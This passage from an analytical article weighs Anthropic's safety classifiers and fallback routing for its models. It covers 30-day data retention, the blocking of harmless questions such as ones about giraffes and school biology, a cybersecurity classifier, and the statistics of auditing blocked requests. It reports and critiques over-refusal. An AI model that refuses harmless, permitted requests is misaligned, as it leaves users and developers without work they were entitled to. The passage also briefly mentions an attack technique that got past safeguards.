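Users also lose privacy. From June, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic to Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, even for business customers. It said it would use the data only for safety purposes, including finding false positives, and would log every time a person viewed the data.

### Whether the wide margin was warranted

Anthropic's best argument is that the realistic alternative in June was a later release. Biologists whose questions went to Opus 4.8 got the model they had been using the day before, while programmers and most other people got a much better one weeks or months earlier than they otherwise would have. This is a strong defence of a broad, visible fallback, but it is much weaker for developers whose software stopped working, and it doesn't apply to the hidden safeguard.

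The individual blocks are harder to defend. An answer about giraffes adds nothing to an attacker's abilities, so L is close to zero and no reasonable threshold would justify blocking it. Anthropic blocked such questions because it didn't yet have a classifier that could reliably separate them from disguised dangerous ones. The August update makes critics' impatience more understandable, since about two months of work removed most of the fallbacks. But some of that work may have required real traffic, which Anthropic couldn't collect before the launch.

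The cybersecurity classifier added in June is harder to justify. Anthropic says much weaker models could do what it blocks, so it prevented little harm while giving programmers more false alarms. The classifier made sense mainly as a way to end a suspension that was hurting everyone more than the false alarms would. It would also have reduced risk if attackers could have extended the Amazon technique to more dangerous tasks, but Anthropic found no sign that the technique exposed such abilities.

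An audit of blocked requests would be of limited help. If experts reviewed 3,000 randomly chosen requests from the safety margin and found none that were dangerous, the rule of three would put the dangerous share below about 1 in 1,000. With c at 0.1 and L at 100,000, the threshold is one in a million, so the margin could still be justified. Showing that it isn't would take about three million reviews with no dangerous request among them. A more practical approach would be for experts to judge, topic by topic, whether an answer could help an attacker. They could clear school biology in an afternoon without knowing how many attackers ask about it.
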